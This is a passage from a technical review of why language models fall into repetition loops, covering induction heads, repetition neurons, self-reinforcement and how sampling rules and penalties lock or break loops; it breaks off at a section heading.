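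Repetition dropout shows that loops depend heavily on a learned tendency to use repeated text, but it doesn't show when that tendency leads to a loop. Human writing contains repetition without looping, and a model trained on it can write several good sentences before it starts to loop. The scores also combine how often loops start with how long they last, and dropout probably reduces both.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, checked both explanations against 17 existing models. Zúñiga started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, gave it only the latest two tokens at each step, and always took the most probable next one. In eight models, a large share of the starts ended in a single token repeating forever. These tokens had high inflow, but so do common words in general. Their inflow stood out from that of tokens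 of similar frequency in only one of the 13 models where the comparison was possible.

Training data did not fully determine the result either. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile. In Pythia, 43% of the starts ended in a self-repeating token, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo. Larger GPT-Neo models often reached the same token as Pythia, a line break, but then produced a different token. This experiment is close to the Markov setting and far from normal text generation. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the self-repeating tokens disappeared in four of six models. The experiment is a good test of inflow, but it can't overturn the results of an experiment that changed the training.

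### When good continuations run out

Loops often begin when a model runs out of relevant content. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat repetition as a fallback for models that lack the knowledge to continue. They wrote prompts to create that situation, such as one that starts a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They gave 95 such list questions to Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, mostly with greedy decoding, and labelled each item as correct, invented or repeated.

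The lists usually started with correct answers, continued with invented ones and ended in repeats. Part of this order follows from the labelling, because an item can only count as a repeat if it has already appeared. But the labelling doesn't explain why correct answers came before invented ones.

Stronger models repeated themselves less and invented more answers. On questions about people who don't exist, Pythia models with under a billion parameters invented answers for about 15% of items, and larger ones did so for over 30%. Early in training, after 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. Raising the temperature also replaced repetition with invented answers, and reduced the number of correct answers. A decoding rule that prevents loops may therefore make a model's missing knowledge harder to notice without supplying it.

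Ivgi and colleagues don't explain how missing knowledge leads to repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for repetition in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. At each of six temperatures, they sampled 20 answers to every problem from two years of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times.

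With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of answers and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student model trained on examples written by QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of answers, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of answers to hard problems and 13% of answers to easy ones.

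Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. The student knows how to restate the fact but can't tell which of five possible steps is correct. The best it can do is divide the 0.7 among them, giving each 0.14. Restating the fact is now the most probable single option, and greedy decoding will choose it. In general, for an easy action with probability $p$ and $n$ steps that the student can't tell apart, this happens when

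$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

A model will loop if restating earlier text brings it back to the same decision. Over-steering could have a similar effect if it weakens the information that separates good continuations from bad ones. The steering vector would then trigger a loop in the same way that ordinary decoding does, even if it did not promote the repeated words.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small transformer trained to navigate a graph. A start node led to a junction with five paths, only one of which reached the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With shorter paths, which made the right choice easier to learn,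 the loops disappeared.

Raising the temperature reduced looping but did not correct the model's probabilities. In a version where the training examples also included wrong paths, the model's routes at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Small errors can also cause loops if they persist. In another version, the training examples followed the five paths at random, so the correct probability of each was 0.2. The trained model deviated slightly from this and tended to favour the same path on each visit. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice, and the model reached the goal in 44.43% of cases, compared with about 99% with sampling. The second most probable path also stayed the same in 60.29% of pairs of consecutive visits. Since greedy decoding never selects that path, the model was not simply copying its own earlier choices.

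Real reasoning has no such clear set of actions, so it is hard to tell how many loops arise this way. In one example that fits this explanation well, Pipis and colleagues took a text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before it started looping and let the teacher continue it greedily. The teacher made progress and did not loop.

### Uncertain before the loop, confident inside it

Mahaut and Franzon call it a paradox that repetition can be both a response to uncertainty and a result of overconfidence. Their measurements suggest confidence in loops that Pythia models began by themselves, where tokens in the first cycle already had high probability and low entropy. When the models instead copied repetition demonstrated in the prompt, they began with low confidence.

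Probabilities were averaged over each cycle, which could have hidden a brief moment of uncertainty. If one token in a 25-token cycle has a probability of 0.2 and the rest 0.95, the average is still 0.92. Any text before the cycle was also placed in the prompt, so the figures leave out earlier choices that led the model towards the loop.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how loops begin by comparing 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Just before a loop of repeated statements, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent. These words often open a new attempt at a problem, where the model's next-token entropy tends to be high. By then, the sentences were already repeating the same ideas in different words. Entropy dropped towards zero when verbatim repetition began. Pipis and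 colleagues saw a more gradual change, with fairly normal probabilities at the start of a loop and rising confidence as it continued.

Both explanations can hold for the same loop at different stages. A model that can't identify a good next step may spread its probability over many options, and greedy decoding then picks a repetition that is only slightly more probable than the rest. Once repetitions accumulate, self-reinforcement makes the next one nearly certain.

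Loops may not all start this way. Duan and colleagues link loops of repeated digits to long calculations, not to a build-up of hesitant words. "Uncertainty" can also mean low confidence in the next token, but Ivgi and colleagues use it to mean missing knowledge. They note that missing knowledge may not appear in the logits, because a fallback can raise the scores of its own tokens once the model has settled on it. High confidence at the start of a loop therefore doesn't rule out their explanation, which makes the explanation hard to test with probabilities alone. A better test would be to supply the missing knowledge just before the loop, and letting the teacher take over comes close to that.

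### Loop rates in recent models

How often loops start depends on the prompt as well as the decoding rule. When Mahaut and Franzon had Pythia greedily continue 16,000 short extracts from the Pile, 82% of the outputs repeated, though they counted a phrase as repeated if it appeared just twice. Chen and Wang used the sampling settings that developers recommend and counted a loop only when at least five consecutive copies covered 60 tokens or more. With prose prompts, none of Qwen3-4B's outputs looped and 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's did. With prompts for structured output, such as tables, lists and JSON records, the rates were 21% and 16%. On three other models, the rate for structured prompts ranged from 1% to 34%.

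Duan and colleagues tested a wider range of reasoning models, including proprietary ones, on AIME 2025 and on LoopBench, their own set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. LoopBench includes long divisions, square roots and logical paradoxes.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.67% | 62.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.33% | 29.29% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.33% | 22.43% |
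| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 0% | 5.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 0% | 4.71% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single looping answer is 3.33%. The proprietary models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may loop less. Both studies of reasoning models include DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. It looped in 6.67% of AIME answers when Duan and colleagues used moderate sampling, and in 37% when Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding. The two studies define loops differently, but the decoding rule probably accounts for most of the gap.

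The high rates of repetition in structured output fit two of the explanations. A list of JSON records has to repeat its field names, so copying earlier text is often correct, and a request for many distinct items can call for more than the model has learned.

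## The attention heads and neurons that copy earlier text

The five-word Markov model keeps no record of what it has written, but it loops because each word always leads to the same next word. A transformer can also use the earlier text. Some of its attention heads make whatever followed the current words last time more likely to come next, and each repetition in a loop gives them more text to copy.

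Several teams have located attention heads that copy earlier text, along with feed-forward neurons that become more active when text starts to repeat, and have switched them off to see whether loops stop. Loops usually become rarer but don't disappear. Switching off randomly chosen parts of the model can also make loops rarer, so a reduction doesn't by itself show that these heads and neurons cause them.

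### The induction circuit

The standard account of copying comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It involves two attention heads in different layers. At each token position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$. It divides its attention among the positions up to $i$ according to how well their keys match the query. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the share that goes to position $j$ is

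$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \leq i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

Take a text that begins "Marta Quell opened the gate. Marta", and suppose each name is one token. With A for "Marta" and B for "Quell", the sequence has the form A B … A. The circuit predicts the next token in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token. The stream at "Quell" now holds the token itself and a mark that it comes after "Marta".
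2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Marta" computes a query that matches positions with the mark "comes after Marta". Much of its attention therefore goes to "Quell".
3. The head copies the identity of that token into the stream at the second "Marta", which raises the logit of "Quell".

An earlier layer has to write the mark into the residual stream before the induction head can use it, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Anthropic's researchers found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

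The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which knowledge of language does not help predict. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such heads promote "sat on the mat" one token at a time, and they would promote a pointless repetition in the same way.

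*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a common way to measure this. The model reads a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens twice in a row. The token at position $t$ in the first copy recurs at position $N + t$, and its original successor stands at $t + 1$. A head's induction score is the average attention it pays from the recurring token to that successor:

$$I = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}}{N-1}$$

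A score of 1 would mean that the head always attends to the right place and nowhere else.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They present strong causal evidence for small models that consist only of attention layers, but mostly correlations for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to predict artificial sequences from the context alone. These models fell to chance level without their induction heads, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to use the pattern.

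### Why two copies are enough

Suppose the context contains "over the bridge and" once, and the model then happens to write "over" again. The circuit can now promote "the", then "bridge", then "and", because each of these steps has occurred before. A loop also needs a step from "and" back to "over", which first occurs in the text when the second copy begins. By the end of the second copy, every step of the cycle has a precedent, and the induction head can attend from "and" to the "over" that followed the previous "and".

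A single-token loop needs even less text. In "bridge bridge", the second word already carries the mark "comes after bridge", so the query from that position matches the position itself. A steering vector that forces the model to write a word twice would therefore be enough for the circuit to continue the loop.

More copies make the signal stronger. Imagine a context with 100 tokens of other text and $m$ copies of a five-token phrase, in which a matching position receives 20 times as much attention as any other. Each copy adds one match and four other tokens, so the share of attention on the correct next token is

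$$\frac{20m}{20m + 4m + 100}$$

If full attention to a token would add 8 to its logit, the head multiplies that token's odds by $e^{8a}$, where $a$ is the share of the head's attention on the token. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Earlier copies | Attention on the loop's next token | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 9 |
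| 5 | 0.45 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 111 |

The share levels off at 0.83, so each new copy eventually adds very little.

With each further copy, the loop's continuation also makes up a larger share of the earlier matches. Suppose "the" occurred three times before the loop, each time followed by a different token, and occurs once in each copy. The token that follows it in the loop then accounts for one match in four after one copy and ten in thirteen after ten. If the repeated sentence contains "the" several times, matching that token alone isn't enough to find the right place. But the definition that Olsson and colleagues use allows heads to match several recent tokens, and in a loop all of these match the earlier copies. This is a plausible mechanism for self-reinforcement.

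### Do these heads take over the output?

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yin and colleagues propose that loops occur when induction heads crowd out the other heads. They divide the attention heads' contribution to the logits into a part from the induction heads, $l_{\text{ind}}$, and a part from the rest, $l_{\text{other}}$, and compare their sizes:

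$$\tau = \frac{\lVert l_{\text{ind}} \rVert}{\lVert l_{\text{ind}} \rVert + \lVert l_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

The toxicity ratio, $\tau$, is unrelated to offensive language. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose sharply over 512 tokens of a repetition task but stayed fairly low on two question-answering benchmarks. When $\tau$ was 0.65 or higher, entropy fell more than five times as fast as when it was below 0.5.

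This is weak evidence about unwanted loops. The task set a target number of repetitions, so copying was the correct response and one would expect the copying heads to be active. The ratio also measures the size of a contribution, not which token it favours. Wang withdrew the preprint in December 2025, saying it needed refinement.

The theory also has problems. It implies that entropy falls by at least $\tau \log|V|$ on average in a single step, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With roughly 150,000 tokens and a ratio of 0.65, the drop would be about 7.7, but the measured entropy in the high-ratio condition was only 4.8 to begin with.

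Wang and colleagues also weakened the induction heads, dividing their output by $\log(t+2)$ at generation step $t$. By their formula, this would lower a ratio from 0.65 to 0.29 after 100 tokens. They report the results inconsistently. They write that the model accurately produced up to 512 copies on request, but a table gives an average of 118.9 for a target of 512. One can reasonably conclude that induction heads become prominent during deliberate repetition, but not that their dominance causes loops.

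### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity changes when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and the Japanese LLM-jp-3-1.8B. A text qualified if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They placed the onset of the loop at the start of the second copy. For each neuron $n$, they then compared the average activation over the 30 tokens after the onset, $\bar a_n$, with the average over the 30 tokens before it, $a_n$:

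$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n - a_n$$

Only a few of the 172,000 to 328,000 neurons in each model had a large $\Delta_n$. In Gemma, the activation of the top four neurons kept rising as the loop continued. The last layer contained the most repetition neurons in every model, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer produce it.

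To test whether these neurons contribute to looping, the researchers took 100 new looping texts per model and set the neurons' activations to zero from the point where the repetition began. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than switching off random neurons did. In one text, Gemma was listing features of a home and got stuck repeating "The driveway?". With its top 600 repetition neurons off, it continued with a normal sentence about what people like in their homes.

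From switching these neurons off, Hiraoka and Inui infer that they account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. That share is hard to establish this way because other parts of the network may compensate, in which case the true share could be larger. Most loops still occur with the neurons off, however.

Hiraoka and Inui also ran the opposite experiment, on texts that didn't loop. From the 51st token onwards, they added 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron, and more texts began to loop as they included more neurons. In a passage about sink drains, Gemma finished its current sentence and then started to repeat sentences from before the intervention. The neurons evidently made the model more likely to copy existing text, instead of promoting particular words. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) induced repetition in a similar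 way with SAE features.

Activating random neurons as a control also produced many looping texts, though fewer than activating repetition neurons did. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable internal states may contribute to repetition.

This control is unusually close to a steering experiment. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In Pythia, adding 1.0 to the activations of a set of random neurons adds the same vector at every token, much like steering in a random direction at several layers. In Gemma and Llama, a second quantity that depends on the text also scales each neuron's output, so the added vector varies from token to token. Loops appeared in both cases, although the neurons were not chosen for any link to repetition or to any concept.

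But the random-neuron effect may come from how the texts were selected. Hiraoka and Inui chose texts that didn't loop, and greedy decoding makes loops common. Any disturbance that sends such a text in a new direction gives the model another chance to loop, at something like its usual rate. Likewise, disturbing a text selected because it loops gives the model another chance to avoid looping. Comparing repetition neurons with random neurons is therefore more useful than comparing intervention with no intervention. A control that changed only one or two tokens and then let the model continue without intervention would show how much of the random-neuron effect comes from the selection.

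Activating many repetition neurons also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeded 100 when Hiraoka and Inui activated 500 of these neurons in Gemma or 800 in Llama. Some of the induced loops may therefore occur because the model can no longer predict text well, as in over-steering.

The connection between repetition neurons and induction heads varies between models. Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers in which they occur in Gemma, Pythia and Llama, and included self-finding heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. In Gemma, both peaks of repetition neurons coincided with peaks of induction heads, although induction heads were most numerous in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia and Llama, repetition neurons did not align strongly with induction heads, though some early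 groups coincided with self-finding heads. A shared layer is only indirect evidence that a head drives a neuron, and different layers don't rule it out, because later neurons can receive what earlier heads have added to the residual stream.

### Removing the heads and neurons together

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested the connection by removing both the neurons and the heads. Most of its experiments use a classification task with Llama-3.1-8B. The model sees ten labelled examples and has to label a new sequence by whether it follows a pattern, as "XHXH" does and "ZEWF" doesn't. The labels are the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model has to learn from the examples which one means "pattern".

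They removed either the 250 strongest repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers or the top 3% of induction heads. The table shows the resulting change in recall, in percentage points. Recall is the share of sequences of a given type that the model labels correctly.

| Pattern | Patterned sequences, neurons removed | Patterned sequences, heads removed | Unpatterned sequences, heads removed |
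|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair (XHXH) | −43 | −77 | +15 |
| Repeated letter (VDDD) | −56 | −77 | +19 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | −68 | −75 | +38 |
| Fruit, then animal | −38 | −53 | +3 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −59 | −63 | +18 |

Removing both groups reduced recall on patterned sequences by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. Removing random neurons and heads together had almost no effect.

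The rise in the last column shows that the model became more inclined to label sequences as unpatterned, rather than simply guessing. This shift lowers recall on patterned sequences and raises it on the others, so the large drops reflect both a loss of pattern recognition and a bias towards one answer. The model also produced some broken output when Doan and colleagues removed more heads.

Doan and colleagues interpret the combined effect as a cascade in which induction heads detect repetition and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) presents this order as an experimental finding. But if the neurons depended entirely on the heads for activation, removing all the relevant heads should do as much damage as removing both groups. Removing both did more damage, which could mean that the neurons also respond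 to something else or that each removal was incomplete. If one removal lets 25% of the signal through and the other 45%, a chain of the two would transmit 11%, close to the observed result. Recording the neurons' activations after removing only the heads would be a more direct test.

There is less evidence on loops themselves. Doan and colleagues took 100 greedily generated texts that contained repetition and removed components at the point where the repetition began. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs, but repetition increased again when they removed larger fractions. Removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, perhaps because of the selection effect described above. Removing repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced it by up to 40%.

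The rebound suggests that copying heads are not the only cause of loops, since removing more of them brought loops back. Removing many heads probably also destroys information that the model needs to find a good continuation, and the model repeats itself as a result. Strong steering may do similar damage without changing any head.

Removing neurons in the middle layers reduced loops but barely affected the classification task, which depended far more on neurons in the final layers. Doan and colleagues take this as evidence against the earlier idea that the middle neurons detect repetition and the final ones merely reproduce it. Copying a pattern when the examples call for it and continuing an unwanted loop evidently rely on overlapping but not identical sets of neurons.

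### Two routes to the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon used paired prompts to compare natural loops with in-context repetition, where the prompt already contains copies of the repeated text. All the prompts with copies led to repetition in every model. Of the natural extracts, 98.9% did in the smallest model and about 83% did in the two larger ones.

They followed the probabilities and the heads' contributions from one cycle to the next. The table summarises what they found in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

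| | Natural loop | In-context repetition |
|---|---|---|
| First cycle | High probability, low entropy | Low probability, high entropy |
| Around the second cycle | Probability remains high | Probability rises markedly |
| Heads that promote repetition | Many, active early and across the network | A few, with strong contributions |
| Later cycles | High confidence, with head activity stable or falling | High confidence |

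The two heads that supported repetition in both settings began contributing to natural loops only after about two cycles. This matches how the induction circuit works, since it requires an earlier copy to continue. No such copy exists until the first cycle is complete, and the step from the end of the phrase back to its beginning first appears when the second copy starts. Something else must therefore produce the first copy and at least the beginning of the second.

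In natural loops, the mechanism appears to be spread over many heads. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model first draws on broad information from the context and moves towards local copying as the repetitions accumulate. If so, the two kinds of loop would become more alike over time. Their suggestion also fits the experiments of Doan and colleagues, who removed heads at the onset of repetition, before the copying heads would normally be fully active.

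Some heads worked against in-context repetition, and their contribution grew as the repetition continued, which the circuit doesn't predict. Mahaut and Franzon propose that these heads may suppress competing continuations but describe their role as uncertain. If they oppose loops in general, loops persist because the copying heads outweigh them, and steering could cause a loop by weakening the opposing heads, without strengthening the copying heads.

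Random sampling also affected the two settings differently. In one pair, the natural prompt was a line about a Justice League film, and the other prompt contained the similar line "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download". Greedy decoding repeated the Mortal Kombat line after both prompts. With top-p sampling after the natural prompt, the model repeated the Justice League title at 0.2 and wrote a sentence about a female lead in a superhero film at 0.6. After the other prompt, it repeated the Mortal Kombat line at both values and even when sampling from all tokens.

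Across the whole set, nearly all outputs still contained repetition when p was below 0.5. When the prompt contained only a few cycles, sampling often changed which words the model repeated, especially after natural prompts. With more cycles, the in-context loops became stable and stayed close to the greedy output even at high values of p, while natural loops kept varying in content. For these tests, Mahaut and Franzon no longer required a cycle to last until the end of the text, so some of the repetitions may have been brief.

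Sampling could help classify steered loops in the same way. A loop that depends on copying should repeat whatever phrase sampling has put into the context, provided the context contains enough copies of it. If a steering vector directly promotes one word, that word should return after a random interruption, even if another phrase has just appeared several times.

In a revised version of their study, Mahaut and Franzon also examined how natural and in-context repetition develop during training. Natural repetition appears early and has no clearly defined circuit, while the heads behind in-context repetition specialise gradually. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time copying heads take to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length. In natural loops, attention falls disproportionately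 on tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon read this as a fallback for when the model can't retrieve anything relevant, which is close to Ivgi and colleagues' explanation of repetition in lists.

The separation between the two forms is clearest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The smallest Pythia model relied heavily on the same two heads in both settings, and their activity jumped at the second cycle. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed signs of the same separation, but Mahaut and Franzon are less confident in interpreting its head measurements. They tested this model on 1,000 extracts instead of 16,000 and at lower numerical precision, which may have affected the results.

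## Why a loop, once begun, is hard to leave

Each time a phrase is repeated, the model becomes more likely to repeat it again. This self-reinforcement makes an established loop likely to continue, and common sampling rules can then make it certain to continue. Holtzman and colleagues described examples of this feedback, and Xu, Liu and colleagues later measured it in detail.

### Each copy makes the next more likely

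Xu and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one 100 times in a row, fed the result to a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and recorded the probability of every token. Because the researchers supplied the copies, the test also covers sentences that the model would never repeat by itself. With $x_{n,l}$ for token $l$ of the copy that follows $n$ earlier ones, and $L$ for the length of the sentence, the average token probability is

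$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

For "I love oranges.", $\mathrm{TP}_0$ includes the probability of "oranges" after "I love", and $\mathrm{TP}_1$ includes its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three sets. The average probability then rose almost steadily with each further copy until it levelled off. Random strings followed the same pattern, so self-reinforcement needs neither grammar nor meaning. A plausible source is a general tendency to reuse earlier names and phrases. The model is unlikely to have learned self-reinforcement from sentences repeated back to back, which make up only about 0.02% of its training text.

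Repetition raised a sentence's probability more strongly when the sentence was probable to begin with. The probability of Wikipedia and book sentences rose faster than that of random strings. When Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding favours probable words, so the sentences it produces start with an advantage. A word that a strong steering vector has forced into the text may lose that advantage when the vector is removed. A steered loop might then need more copies than an ordinary one to continue without the vector, although the results for random strings suggest that it could continue.

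Further training can reverse the effect. Xu and colleagues trained the model on artificially repeated sentences to make each copy half as probable as the one before. Duplicates fell from 14.5% to 2.85% of the sentences in greedy output. The strongest form of unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of tokens already in the context, removed almost all duplicate sentences. Self-reinforcement remained, however, so a loop could still be just as hard to leave once it began.

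### The survival of a loop

Lee and colleagues saw the same rapid rise when they repeated a sentence about a peaceful cemetery. Their bound on degenerate output includes the probability of staying in a repetitive region, which they point out can't be observed directly. Chen and Wang avoid this problem by following one exact loop.

Suppose the context already contains $k$ copies of a phrase of $L$ tokens. While the loop continues, there is only one possible text, so a researcher can write it out in advance, feed it to the model and compute the probability of each step. Let $q_{j,l}$ be the probability that the sampler picks token $l$ of the phrase after $j$ complete copies. The probability of completing one more copy is

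$$Q_j = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{j,l}$$

and if $T_k$ is the number of further complete copies before the first deviation,

$$P(T_k \geq m) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

If every token in a repeated ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.99, sampling from all tokens completes one more copy with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ and twenty more with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. On average, the loop lasts another 9.5 copies before it ends.

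Self-reinforcement makes this estimate too low, because the probabilities rise as the loop continues. If the chance of escape is 10% during the next copy and halves with each later copy, the loop has an 81% chance of never ending, even though escape is possible at every step. In general, an endless loop has a positive probability under this kind of sampling only if the escape probabilities, $1 - Q_j$, add up to a finite number.

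The same calculation works for a steered model. Computing the product along one loop with and without the steering vector would show how much the vector helps keep that loop going.

### When sampling removes the exit

Top-p sampling at 0.9 raises the probability of twenty more copies of the ten-token phrase from 0.13 to 1, because each token in the phrase has a probability above 0.9 and the sampler therefore discards every alternative.

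Chen and Wang derive the exact condition for such a lock under several sampling rules. One of these rules, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. The last three columns of the table apply the conditions to invented cases, each with a probability for the loop's next token and one for the most probable alternative.

| Rule | The loop's next token locks when | 0.50, rival 0.30 | 0.60, rival 0.05 | 0.95, rival 0.02 |
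|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from all tokens | Never | Open | Open | Open |
| Top-p at 0.9 | Its probability is at least 0.9 | Open | Open | Locked |
| Min-p at 0.1 | Every rival has less than a tenth of its probability | Open | Locked | Locked |
| Greedy decoding | It is more probable than any rival | Locked | Locked | Locked |

Greedy decoding locks a token as soon as it becomes the most probable, which helps explain why greedy loops are so common. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p sampling also makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a token when top-p is 0.9.

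A loop is inescapable only if truncation leaves a single candidate token at every position. Suppose top-p sampling at 0.9 leaves only the loop's token at nine of the phrase's ten positions. At the tenth, the loop's token has a probability of 0.85 and another token has 0.10, so the sampler keeps both and picks the loop's token with probability 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The probability of twenty more copies of the phrase is then only 0.11, slightly less than in the original example without truncation.

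Chen and Wang measured how often complete locks occur by repeating sentences and hand-written fragments up to 200 times in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The median token's probability exceeded 0.9 from the first repetition. Half of the sentences exceeded 0.9 at every position only after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. The next table gives, for five of the models, the share of 150 repeated texts that remained locked throughout the last ten measured repetitions. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance.

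| Model | Top-p at 0.9 | With presence penalty of 1 | With frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | With frequency penalty, whole context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 77% | 56% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 77% | 67% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 19% | 15% | 0% |

None of the texts locked in any model when sampling from all tokens.

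Real loops can last even without locks. Chen and Wang also had two models generate 360 structured outputs each, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the recommended settings, 59 outputs from Qwen3-4B and 54 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the limit. When they kept the temperature at 0.6 but stopped discarding tokens, no position could lock, yet 53 and 40 outputs still looped to the limit. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the counts to 24 and 0. A higher temperature also prevents some loops from starting, so these figures don't isolate its effect on escape. But they do show that a loop with a very small chance of escape can last until the output limit, just as a locked loop would.

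### Penalties that stop growing

The failure of the presence penalty in most models follows from the lock condition. Write $\mathrm{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ for the log-odds of a probability. If a penalty subtracts $d$ from the logit of the loop's next token, the token still locks under top-p with threshold $\pi$ whenever

$$\mathrm{logit}(q) - d \geq \mathrm{logit}(\pi)$$

A probability of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 to log-odds of 2.2. A penalty of up to 2.4 on the repeated token's logit therefore leaves its probability at 0.9 or higher, so the ten-token phrase stays locked in. Penalising the competing tokens as well makes escape even harder.

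A frequency penalty of 0.5 per appearance reaches 2.5 after five copies, which is enough to break the loop if the competing tokens have not yet appeared in the context. But if the penalty counts only the last 64 tokens, as llama.cpp does by default, a token that occurs once in a ten-token phrase can be counted at most seven times. The penalty then never exceeds 3.5, so a token with a probability of 0.997 stays locked however many times the phrase repeats. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds in the eleven models ranged from about 6 to 18, or probabilities from 0.9975 to almost exactly 1. A penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability at which a loop locks. A penalty that keeps growing will eventually exceed the log-odds, as long as tokens that have not yet appeared retain some probability.

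The sampler DRY penalizes tokens that would continue a repeated passage, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. To protect formatting, however, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Matches in a repeated JSON record therefore stay short, which limits the penalty. Chen and Wang tested the effect of these breaks by inserting colons at regular intervals into repeated text. With six tokens between colons, 61% of the texts that locked under top-p alone stayed locked under DRY, but with eight tokens only 0.2% did.

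In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 loops ran to the length limit with DRY alone. None did after the addition of a penalty that grows with the number of copies, whatever their formatting. Loops still began in 34 outputs, but on the two models with detailed figures they typically ended after five or six repetitions.

### What changes inside the model

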